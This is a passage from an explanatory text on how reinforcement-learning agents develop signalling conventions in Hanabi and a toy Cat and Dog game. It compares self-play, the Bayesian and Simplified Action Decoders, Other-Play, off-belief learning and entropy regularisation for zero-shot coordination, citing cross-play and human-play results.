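Many of the agents that play Hanabi use a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(h, a), of how many more points the team will score if a player takes action a after observing the history h. In Cat and Dog, these estimates fit in a table of 20 numbers. Alice can see either of two animals and has four actions, which gives 8 estimates. Bob can see a light that is on, a light that is off, a cat or a dog, and he has three actions, which gives 12. Hanabi has far too many histories for a table, so a neural network computes the estimates, and the same network usually plays every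 seat.

Training repeats a simple loop from an arbitrary beginning:

1. **Random start.** The estimates begin as arbitrary numbers, so the policy they imply is arbitrary too.
2. **Exploration.** On each turn, the player usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. With a small probability ε, it takes a random action instead. Without these experiments, an option that did badly at first might never get another chance.
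3. **Value update.** When the score R comes in, the estimate for each action taken moves part of the way towards it: Q ← Q + α(R − Q). The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. In longer games, the target is the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next turn, so lessons from the end of a game gradually spread back to its beginning.
4. **Greedy policy.** After training, the designers set ε to zero. The agent now always takes its greedy action, and its joint policy is fixed.

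A convention forms when the estimates for sending a signal and the estimates for responding to it shift together, even though none of the steps above explicitly involves a convention.

### Cat and Dog from a random start

At first Bob picks one of his three options at random. If Alice uses the light, the team averages (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. Removing the wall is much worse, because it subtracts 5 and Bob has not yet learned to name an animal he can see. Bailing out earns 1, so it is Alice's best choice. Hu and colleagues saw this behaviour in agents they trained to be the best possible partner for a random player.

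The table shows what Alice's options are worth, on average, as Bob learns.

| How Bob plays | Alice bails out | Alice removes the wall | Alice uses the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | −4.83 | 0.17 |
| Names an animal he can see, otherwise at random | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Names an animal he can see, bails out at a light | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Names an animal he can see, reads the light by a code Alice shares | 1 | 5 | 10 |

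Alice sometimes removes the wall while exploring, and Bob then learns to say "cat" when he sees a cat. He can learn this without any agreement with Alice, and once he has, removing the wall earns 5. But as long as Alice turns the light on only by accident, it comes on as often for dogs as for cats. Guessing from it earns Bob an average of 0 and bailing out earns him 0.5, so he bails out. Using the light therefore earns only 0.5, so Alice removes the wall instead.

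Learning can stop at a score of 5 because neither player can raise it by changing alone. If Alice tries the light again, Bob bails out and the team gets 0.5. If Bob tries guessing from the light, he is wrong half the time. To reach 10, Alice has to start using the light differently for cats and dogs while Bob starts guessing from it.

Both players may explore in the same round. With ε = 0.1, Alice turns the light on at random in one round in 40, and Bob guesses correctly at random in one in 30, so the two coincide about once in 1,200 rounds. Suppose this happens with a cat. With a learning rate of 0.5, Alice's estimate for turning on the light rises from 0.5 to 5.25, just above her estimate of 5 for removing the wall, and Bob's estimate for answering "cat" rises from 0 to 5. Both will favor these actions the next time there is a cat. With a learning rate of 0.1, Alice's estimate reaches only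 1.45, so she keeps removing the wall and the discovery is gradually lost.

A high learning rate also makes a code easy to lose. If Bob's estimate for "cat" is nearly 10 and Alice accidentally turns the light on for a dog, his estimate falls to about 0 and he goes back to bailing out. Inertia protected Cochran and Barrett's human subjects against this kind of slip.

Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents on the game and reported none that had settled for taking down the wall. This is probably because a team can find a code before Bob has learned what to do when the wall comes down. Suppose Bob happens to answer "on" with "cat" 40 per cent of the time and "dog" 30 per cent, and otherwise bails out. When Alice sees a cat, turning the light on is then worth 4 − 3 + 0.15 = 1.15, slightly more than bailing out. When she sees a dog, it is worth −0.85. She starts to turn the light on only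 for cats, so "on" becomes a reliable sign of a cat and Bob learns to answer "cat" more often.

A team can also get stuck at an intermediate score. If Alice uses the light for cats and removes the wall for dogs, and Bob bails out whenever the light stays off, the team averages 7.5, and neither player can raise that average by changing strategy alone.

### How chance picks the code

The process is easier to see without the wall and without bailing out, so that Alice only uses the light and Bob only guesses. Let a be how much more often Alice turns the light on for a cat than for a dog, and let b be how much more often Bob answers "cat" to "on" than to "off". Both lie between −1 and 1. Bob is right with probability ½(1 + ab), so the average score is

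10ab

The team scores 10 at a = b = 1, where "on" means cat, and at a = b = −1, where "on" means dog. At a = b = 0, it is in the babbling equilibrium. Changing either a or b alone has no effect when the other is 0.

In this simplified game, however, babbling doesn't last. Raising a improves the score in proportion to b, and raising b improves it in proportion to a. If both players keep adjusting at the same rate to raise the score, the sum a + b moves further from zero while their difference shrinks. The sign of the sum at the start therefore determines which code they adopt. If Alice begins at a = 0.10 and Bob at b = −0.04, their leanings conflict and the team starts with a slightly negative score, but Alice's leaning is stronger, so Bob eventually adopts it.

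The initial estimates are random, so the sum is as likely to be negative as positive. Training runs that reach 10 therefore split about evenly between the two codes, and random pairings of them average 0.

Restoring the wall and the option to bail out makes it much harder for the agents to stop babbling. Bob bails out when he sees a light unless he is more than 52.5 per cent confident of what it means, so a slight bias in how Alice uses the light no longer changes his greedy action. Having a safe option can therefore keep a team from developing useful signals, even though it protects the team from bad ones.

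### Why testing one action at a time misjudges a code

Changing one part of a code can lower the score, as in Cat and Dog, even when the whole new code would be just as good or better. Bard and colleagues note that agents can therefore misjudge a signal when they use common exploration methods, which change one action at a time.

Suppose a Hanabi team uses colour hints to mean "discard your fourth card" but would score more if the hints meant "play your newest card". One player explores by naming a colour when the partner's newest card is playable. The partner discards the fourth card, the game goes slightly worse, and the player lowers its estimate of that hint's value. The new code may still be better, but the player has tried only one message from it, and the partner interpreted that message using the old code.

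Exploration also makes signals harder to read, as Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show. When a partner takes action u, an observer can update the probability of each possible situation s:

P(s | u) ∝ [(1 − ε) × 1(u is the greedy action in s) + ε/|U|] × P(s)

Here |U| is the number of available actions, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rules out situations in which the partner would have preferred another action. The second term is the same in every situation, so it adds no information and preserves some of the earlier uncertainty.

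The effect is small for common signals and severe for rare ones. A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 actions. Suppose a team reserves one of them for a situation that comes up 2 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.01, a partner who sees the signal can be 98 per cent sure of the situation. This falls to 79 per cent at ε = 0.1, and to 30 per cent at ε = 0.5, where most of the signals are accidents. A partner who trains under that much exploration may be right to ignore the signal, and then sending it earns no reward. Signals like the finesse, which depend on unusual situations, are probably among the most vulnerable.

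To make signals clear, Bard and colleagues reduced ε, the probability of a random action, to zero within the first 1,000 training steps for one of their agents. This also stopped the agent's random experiments almost as soon as training began.

### Two Action Decoders

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach, in which the agents explore whole codes instead of single actions. On each turn, their method (BAD) works like this:

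1. From everything that all players can see, each player computes the same probabilities for the hidden cards. Foerster and colleagues call this the public belief.
2. A shared policy, which uses only public information, chooses a complete instruction for the player whose turn it is. The instruction specifies one action for every set of cards that the player might be looking at.
3. The player looks at the actual cards and takes the action that the instruction specifies.
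4. The other players know the instruction too, so they rule out every set of cards for which it specified a different action.

The players draw the instruction at random, but they all draw the same one because they share a random seed before the game. This lets the team experiment while players can still fully interpret each other's actions.

In Cat and Dog, an instruction assigns one of Alice's four possible actions to each of the two animals, so there are 16 instructions. Two of these are the light codes. When the shared policy draws "on for a cat, off for a dog", Bob knows the code before he sees the light, and if it comes on, he rules out a dog. He doesn't need to practise this code. He only needs to know that he should name an animal when he is certain of it, which he can also learn from rounds without the wall. The score of 10 then reinforces the whole code. The reverse code also earns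 10, so BAD makes a code easier to find but doesn't make separate runs more likely to find the same one.

Tracking exact beliefs is impractical in Hanabi because two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept approximate probabilities for each card separately and updated them from samples of 3,000 hands during training. After 16.3 billion steps, their agent, BAD, averaged 24.17 points in two-player games under partial scoring and 23.92 under strict scoring, with a perfect score in almost 59 per cent of games. Two simpler agents, which used a recurrent network instead of BAD's Bayesian belief, averaged 23.62 and 23.92 under partial scoring after 20 to 21 billion steps of self-play. BAD's average was 0.25 to 0.55 points higher.

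Foerster and colleagues found some of the resulting conventions in the game records. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner played their newest card next more than 80 per cent of the time, whether or not that card was red or yellow. A player usually knows least about the newest card, so the convention lets one hint do what would otherwise take two. After a hint of white or blue, the partner discarded the newest card more than a quarter of the time. Players sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to tell their partner something. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the information players had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

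All of their strongest agents used two colours, red and yellow, to mean "play your newest card". Such a rule may help agents play well, but the game gives no reason to choose red and yellow, because its rules treat all five colours alike.

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) addresses unreadable signals with less computation. During training, each player selects two actions. The game carries out the exploratory one, and the partners also receive the greedy one as an extra input. If Alice's code is "on for a cat" but exploration makes her leave the light off, Bob sees that the light is off and learns from the extra input that she would have turned it on, so he can still use that round to learn what "on" means. After training, ε is zero, so Alice always takes her greedy action and Bob no longer needs the extra input.

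This is allowed because the agents train together in one program and only have to play independently afterwards. SAD removes the ε/|U| term from the observer's update. But Alice still tries one action at a time, so SAD doesn't test whole codes as BAD does.

### What the Hanabi Challenge found

In 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and tested existing methods on it. Their largest experiment used an actor-critic agent, which directly learns a probability for each action. A second output of its network, the critic, predicts the score. When an action leads to a higher score than predicted, training makes that action more likely.

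This agent trained for 20 billion steps. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, on marcgbellemare.info, equates this to roughly 300 million games, or 166 million hours of play for people who take 30 seconds over each move. The best two-player agent averaged 22.73 points under strict scoring, close to the 22.99 averaged by SmartBot, a hand-written program. The best five-player agent averaged 16.80. Another hand-written program averaged a much higher 24.89 in five-player Hanabi by encoding a message for every partner in each hint, using arithmetic that all players had to know in advance.

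More training seemed unlikely to close the gap, because the learning curves had mostly flattened. The main experiments also obscured how often agents stalled at low scores, because they trained populations of 30 to 50 agents and carried over settings from the more successful ones. Bard and colleagues therefore trained 50 two-player agents separately, all with the same settings. About a third of them scored below 15 points and appeared to have stopped improving.

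Some of these agents may have been stuck with a poor convention, like the Cat and Dog team that keeps removing the wall. But agents can also stall for other reasons. In *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a simplified Hanabi in which players see their own cards and so don't need hints. Five runs of PPO, a popular algorithm, still levelled off at different scores, averaging just above 20, while an older, simpler algorithm kept improving to 23.72.

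The learning curves in that experiment show how much an agent has to discover before signals matter. Agents trained with the older algorithm at first played cards recklessly, lost every life, and scored zero. They then almost stopped playing cards, and only later began to play them more often again. Grooten and colleagues had encouraged this recovery with extra rewards for playing cards.

Successful agents in the Hanabi Challenge reached similar scores using different conventions. One actor-critic agent used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard their fourth card. Another used the different colours to indicate which card its partner should play. If the two played together, the second might name a colour to get a card played, and the first might discard a card instead. Agents also differed in which position in the hand a rank hint referred to.

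Bard and colleagues took the ten best of the separately trained agents and had every pairing play 1,000 games. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored essentially zero with every partner except their own copy. Scores also fell sharply in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another. *A Cooperative Benchmark* puts the average for mixed two-player teams at 2 or 3 points, compared with 5.1 for a simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random.

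### Higher scores, same incompatibility

Self-play scores have since come close to the maximum. By 2021, Hu and colleagues had used a faster training system to reach 24.27 points with two players and 24.32 with three, after 40 hours of training on a few processors. They used a plain form of Q-learning that treats the team's value as the sum of one estimate per player. Adding SAD no longer improved the scores. With enough data, agents can apparently learn to interpret their partners' moves even when some of those moves are random exploration.

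The best two-player agent up to 2022 averaged 24.62 points and got a perfect score in about 76 per cent of games, according to a survey by Grooten and colleagues. It combined Q-learning with search during play. A hand-written program with search added held the records for three, four and five players, which were between 24.83 and 24.96. A perfect average is impossible because in some shuffles necessary cards are too deep in the deck. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known two-player result for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

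Better self-play did not make the agents compatible with each other. Hu and colleagues tested twelve SAD agents from an earlier project. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other.

### Runs that agreed

Separate training runs can reach similar conventions. Bard and colleagues also tested Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that had trained for 100 million steps. Its runs had very similar learning curves and ended with similar strategies. The Rainbow agents that Bard and colleagues examined mainly gave rank hints, typically to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. They named colours three to four times less often than the actor-critic agents did, and no colour seemed to have a special meaning. They therefore avoided the arbitrary choice of which colour to give a special meaning.

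Bard and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the runs agreed. First, Rainbow's network received only the current state of the game and the last action, which rules out many strategies that a network with a longer memory could learn. Second, Rainbow explored heavily at the start of training and lost all its lives in every game, so its estimates would all have drifted towards zero. Separate runs may then have begun the rest of their training from nearly the same point, despite different initial weights.

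The SAD agents provide a rough check on these conjectures. They also used Q-learning with random exploration, but their recurrent networks could remember earlier turns, and they ended up with incompatible conventions. This suggests that limited memory mattered more, although the two kinds of agent also differed in other ways, including how they explored and how long they trained. It is also unclear how well two Rainbow runs would have played together, because Bard and colleagues judged the runs nearly identical and included only one in their cross-play test.

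The short memory may also have limited how well Rainbow could play, because an agent that remembers only the last action will struggle to learn a convention that spans several turns. The best two-player Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 points, about two fewer than the best actor-critic agent, but the actor-critic agent had trained for 200 times as many steps.

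## Can a training rule keep agents from inventing arbitrary conventions?

The Rainbow runs in the Hanabi Challenge agreed by luck, since nobody had designed their training to produce agreement. Researchers working on zero-shot coordination try to produce it deliberately, by looking for a training rule that developers can apply independently and still end up with compatible agents.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe several firms that build self-driving cars. The cars meet every day in traffic situations that nobody foresaw, so the firms can't agree in advance on how to handle each one. But they can agree on how to train their cars, and the question is which training rule they should choose.

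To test a training rule, developers each use it to train a joint policy for the same game, then keep one player and discard the rest. The kept players then play together once. The developers are not allowed to share random seeds or names for the actions, so one developer's "lever 3" may be another's "lever 8". The rule also has to work for games in general. It doesn't have to be an algorithm, and Hayler and colleagues tried written principles for language models.

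Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the separate training is meant to imitate people thinking a problem through on their own, and the shared rule is meant to imitate their common way of thinking.

### The lever game

In Hu and colleagues' main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise, they receive nothing. If all ten levers pay 1 and have no markings, the strangers can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten and receive an average of 0.1.

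Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. A well-trained self-play agent pulls one of the nine, never the 0.9 lever, because its copy makes the same choice. But two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers. They match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that separately trained agents can both identify.

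The distinct lever's reward can be much smaller than the others'. If nine identical levers each give a reward of 1, strangers do better choosing a distinct lever that gives anything more than 1/9. This lever is a focal point, but unlike noon or heads, it stands out by its reward, so two agents can find it from the rules of the game without any shared culture.

Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense only if the partner reasons in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to be the best partner for a population of self-play agents would pull one of the other nine levers, for an average reward of 1/9, because none of the self-play agents pull the 0.9 lever. Zero-shot coordination therefore assumes, unlike ad-hoc teamwork, that the partner's developer is also trying to solve the problem.

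### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training objective called Other-Play. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations, actions and observations that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two levers that each have a payoff of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever changes the payoffs. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue throughout is a symmetry, but swapping the 1s and the 2s changes the rules, because every stack must start with a 1.

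Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. Other-Play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

Here Φ is the set of symmetries, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy relabelled by the symmetry φ. A joint policy scores highly only if each player also does well with relabelled versions of its partner. Another developer's training run could just as easily have produced any of those versions.

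In the lever game, suppose the policy is for both players to pull lever 3, which pays 1. Relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine identical levers equally often, so the policy's Other-Play score is 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so the policy of pulling it still scores 0.9.

The same calculation applies to Cat and Dog, where swapping "on" and "off" is a symmetry. If Alice uses the light, half of the relabellings give Bob the opposite code, so her policy averages 0, just as it would with a stranger. Removing the wall scores 5 under every relabelling, so Alice learns to remove it when trained with Other-Play.

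Hu and colleagues argue that developers who share no labels cannot do better than this. Their training cannot favour one version of a policy over a relabelled version, so when their agents meet, each player has in effect been relabelled independently at random. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so this gives the same average score as relabelling only the partner at random, which is what Other-Play does. The Other-Play score is therefore what these developers can expect, and the rule picks the policy with the highest one. The argument assumes that all the best policies are relabelled versions of each other, which is false in some games.

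The training program draws a random relabelling for each player at the start of every game. In Hanabi, this is one of the 120 possible shuffles of the five colours. When one player's network names red, its partner's network might receive green. The program relabels the cards too, so the hint still describes them correctly. But the players can't establish a code in which "red" means "play your newest card", because the partner would have to give every colour that same meaning.

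### Other-Play in Hanabi and with people

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the method that lets partners see a player's greedy action during training. They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Some agents also learned, as an auxiliary task, to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either.

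| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points with practically no loss in self-play. The auxiliary task alone raised it slightly more, but that task was designed for Hanabi, so developers who agreed to use it would be agreeing on something specific to this game. Other-Play's cross-play score of 15.32 is therefore probably the better measure of what the general rule achieved.

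In one pair of ordinary SAD agents, the first named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Training with Other-Play got rid of such codes. The best agent trained this way mostly used colour hints to mark a card worth keeping, or to add to the information a rank hint would give the partner. Hu and colleagues say that experienced human players do not usually play this way but can easily understand it.

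Some arbitrary conventions survived. One agent named any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not disrupt this convention, because every colour means the same thing. Agents with the simplest networks were almost perfectly compatible, while larger networks developed more varied strategies.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent got easier cards.

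People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). These averages use partial scoring. Teams lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

The self-play agent in this test had been fairly compatible with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, averaging 20.99 with them, but it still played badly with people. Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary for playing well with people, and this result suggests that it is not sufficient.

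### Unknown symmetries and tied policies

Someone has to supply Other-Play with the symmetries of the game. This is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are clearly interchangeable, but finding all the symmetries of a large game automatically can take an infeasible amount of computation. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn them approximately by looking for relabellings that turn one high-scoring policy into another, even if those relabellings don't preserve the game's rules exactly.

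This broader definition helps in a game where two players can earn 1 immediately by both choosing action 0, or 1 a step later by both choosing action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not an exact symmetry of the game, and ordinary Other-Play does not account for it. But both policies earn the same total, so separate training runs could settle on different ones. Muglich and colleagues count the swap as a symmetry. They report better cross-play with learned symmetries than with the game's exact symmetries, although their search may miss some symmetries.

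Other-Play can have several incompatible solutions even with a complete list of symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The levers are identical, so both players choose at random in the first round.

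If the players choose the same lever in the first round, they can use that shared result to guarantee a match in the second. Both can repeat the lever that worked, or both can switch to the other one. If the first round fails, both choose at random again. Each policy averages 0.5 when both players use it, and each is optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always choose different levers after a successful first round, so together they average −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, both policies emerged.

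They suggest that such ties may explain part of the gap between self-play and cross-play that remained in Hanabi with Other-Play. The rule that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" fits this explanation, since "play your fourth card" would preserve the colour symmetry equally well.

One solution is to give all developers the same tie-breaking rule. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with fixed random weights to assign a number to each possible course of the game. Each developer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this is an optimal solution to the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, and the resulting agents were compatible in their experiments.

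Treutlein and colleagues consider the result a reason to change the problem. A network of random numbers is as arbitrary as a rule that "on" means cat, so developers who share such a network have still agreed on a convention. In the revised problem, developers may share high-level ideas but not labels, random seeds, parameters or code. They could share the idea "repeat what worked", for example, which solves the two-round game. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes the revised problem hard to state mathematically.

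Other games offer no way to break the symmetry in advance. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use a game in which two agents must pick the same card from five, none of which stands out. Other-Play prevents an agent from always choosing green but gives it no other way to choose, so agents that haven't trained together match only one time in five. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner's network was attending a moment earlier, and trained the agents to attend to the same objects. In three games, this gave the best cross-play scores of the methods they compared. But it requires more than a shared training rule, because every developer has to build agents that reveal their attention in a form other agents can use.

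### Off-belief learning

In 2021, Hu and colleagues proposed a method that needs no list of symmetries. In self-play, Bob's reading of the light depends on how Alice uses it, and how she uses it depends on his reading. Either code can therefore sustain itself. Off-belief learning (OBL) breaks this circle by fixing in advance how players interpret past actions:

1. **Choose a base policy, π₀.** For the first level, it picks every action at random.
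2. **Interpret the past.** Given the history h, work out how likely each hidden situation s would be if everyone had followed π₀ so far.
3. **Evaluate the future.** For each action a, estimate the average score over those situations if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. **Improve.** Make π₁ more likely to choose actions with higher estimates, and repeat until it settles.
5. **Move up a level.** Use π₁ as the base policy for learning π₂, and so on.

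The estimate in the third step is

Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) × V(s, a, π₁)

where the sum runs over the hidden situations, and V is the expected score if the player takes action a in situation s and everyone then follows π₁.

In Cat and Dog, Bob moves last. A random Alice would turn the light on as often for a cat as for a dog, so at level 1 Bob learns nothing from the light and bails out. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and names it.

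With this Bob, removing the wall is Alice's best option. The best partner for a random player bails out instead, because she expects Bob to guess at random even when he can see the animal. An Alice trained with OBL treats past actions as random but expects future play to be sensible, so she can give up some reward to reveal information and count on Bob to use it.

The same backward reasoning shows why separate runs agree. The last player's beliefs depend only on π₀, which does not change during training, so the value of each final action is fixed. This fixes the values for the player before, and so on back to the first move. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so ties cannot make runs differ. Hu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for a given base policy and a given amount of randomness in choosing actions.

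Hanabi has too many hidden situations to list, so Hu and colleagues trained a separate network on games played by the base policy to predict a player's own hand from what the player had observed. On each training turn, the program samples an imaginary hand from this network, works out what the chosen action would lead to with that hand, and updates the estimates from the result. Training therefore never rewards the agent for learning a secret link between a partner's hints and the real cards. Giving an agent the predicted hands as extra information would not be enough, because the agent could ignore them and still invent conventions.

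### What the levels do in Hanabi

The table shows two-player results for OBL and for Other-Play on the same network. The last two columns give the scores with two unfamiliar agents, one that mainly uses rank hints to get cards played and one that mainly uses colour hints.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinting agent | With colour-hinting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
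| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 is grounded play, in which players interpret past actions only by their literal content. It scores almost 21 points, so a Hanabi team can score well without conventions. The level 1 player knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it played. It knew only the rank of another 28 per cent, but these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

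A level 2 player assumes that its partner acted as a level 1 player would. Level 1 players prefer to share useful facts, so a level 2 player infers from a hint about a card that the card is more likely to be worth playing. People reason about a partner's intent in a similar way. This reasoning brings conventions back, but each level derives them from the level below instead of from the accidents of a training run. Scores rise by about three points from level 1 to level 4, and cross-play stays within 0.4 points of self-play throughout. With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

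The last two columns show a limit of both methods. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently settled on rank hints. The rank-hinting agent was also trained with Other-Play, which explains the score of 22.81. Other-Play agents did very poorly with a partner that used colours. From level 2 to level 4, OBL agents got better with the colour-hinting partner and slightly worse with the rank-hinting one. A training rule can lead all the agents trained with it to the same convention without making that convention clear to anyone else.

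OBL can also fail when every agent is trained with it. In Cat and Dog, Hu and colleagues found that separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, although in theory they should not. A level 1 Alice almost never touches the light, so the next level has very few examples to learn its meaning from. Small errors can then look like a code. Hu and colleagues suggest making the policies more random to correct this.

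The proof also requires players to move one at a time. Developers can meet this requirement in games with simultaneous moves by putting the moves in a fixed order and hiding the first player's choice from the second. But this works poorly in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each lever paying 1 is worth 0.1 and the distinct lever only 0.09. The second player therefore picks one of the nine levers paying 1, and the first player's best choice is also one of those nine. They average 1/9, while Other-Play earns 0.9.

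### More randomness in ordinary self-play

Specialised methods may not be necessary in every game. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents by ordinary self-play with a version of PPO. Such algorithms often include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus several times larger than usual and, after training, had the agents always take their most probable action.

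In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. In four-player games, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Forkel and colleagues' own version of OBL reached 24.30 with two players after six levels. They trained only four agents per setting, but the differences between settings are far larger than the variation between runs.

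The entropy bonus is highest when the policy is completely random, so it pulls every run towards the same point. With a small bonus, training can still stop at either of the two light codes in Cat and Dog, but a large enough bonus leaves only one stopping point. This stopping point has to respect the game's symmetries, because otherwise relabelling it would produce a second one. Forkel and colleagues prove this for an idealised form of training with exact calculations. Bard and colleagues similarly conjecture that heavy early exploration made the Rainbow runs agree.

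These agents still use conventions, but they have learned much the same ones as each other. Their score of 24.45 is more than three points above grounded play, so they must be inferring more from hints than the literal content.

The method fails when good play requires reliable partners. In one version of Cat and Dog, the penalty for removing the wall is 3, and Alice learns to remove it when trained with enough randomness. In another version the penalty is 8, so removing the wall is worth 2 and bailing out is worth 1. Any bonus large enough to suppress the codes then also makes Bob too erratic to name an animal in plain view, and Alice learns to bail out. In Yokai, a more recent cooperative game, runs became compatible only with so much randomness that the agents barely learned to play.

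### Does it matter who writes the code?

Zero-shot coordination is meant for developers who work separately, but researchers nearly always test it by running one program with different random seeds. A rule that looks reliable in this test might still fail when two teams write their own programs from the same description.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether agents trained with different implementations of Other-Play cooperate as well in Yokai as agents trained with the same one. They created 22 implementations by changing details such as the type and depth of the network, its initial weights and the learning rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded half of the implementations because the agents played too poorly even in self-play. Among the other 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together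 and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference.

This result supports the standard test, but it covers only one game, one training rule and one underlying algorithm. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether OBL would do as well. One team also produced all the variations, and two teams working from a written description might differ in ways that team didn't think to vary.

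Forkel and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Changing the weight of the entropy bonus, which a developer could easily regard as a detail, changed two-player cross-play scores in Hanabi by nine points. Agents trained with different weights were almost perfectly compatible when both weights were high and close together. Developers might therefore need to agree only on a rough value, but they would have to know that the weight matters.

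### The objection from history

People often coordinate in ways that these methods rule out. Most of Schelling's respondents said heads, although swapping heads and tails is a symmetry of the game. The H-Group's members use conventions they learned from other players. An arbitrary convention like this works because the partners share a history, and an agent that doesn't use one can lose points unnecessarily. If the ten levers were numbered, two people might well both pull lever 1 and earn more than the 0.9 that Other-Play earns.

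Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots trained in separate self-play runs would crash half the time, so slowing down is the sensible choice for strangers. But in a country where everyone keeps right, a robot that slowed down for all oncoming traffic would be a nuisance. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) raises the same problem for artificial partners, because agents built to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them.

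Respecting symmetry restricts how an agent chooses a convention, but not which convention it ends up with. In the two-round lever game, players who repeat what worked choose a lever at random in the first round and, if they match, choose it again in the second. This rule treats all the levers alike, yet the resulting convention is arbitrary because it depends on a chance match. Cochran and Barrett's subjects built their codes in much the same way, by keeping responses that had succeeded.

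Knowing other people's habits can also remove a symmetry. Once Alice knows that most Bobs read "on" as cat, swapping "on" and "off" changes her situation, so her choice of code is no longer arbitrary.

This supports the general approach more than it supports the existing agents. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that OBL does not capture how people adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game. It also does not give an agent the conventions a community has developed over years of play. Fukushima and Puphal found that no OBL agent, at any level, learned to use hints that point to a card other than the one they touch.

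The board game club's results suggest that avoiding arbitrary codes still helps with human partners. Paired with a human proxy (a model trained to imitate recorded human play), level 4 OBL agents averaged 16.76 points, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play agents and 0.83 for SAD agents. But the OBL agents scored seven points less with the proxy than with each other.

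## How do the conventions of people and agents compare on one scale?

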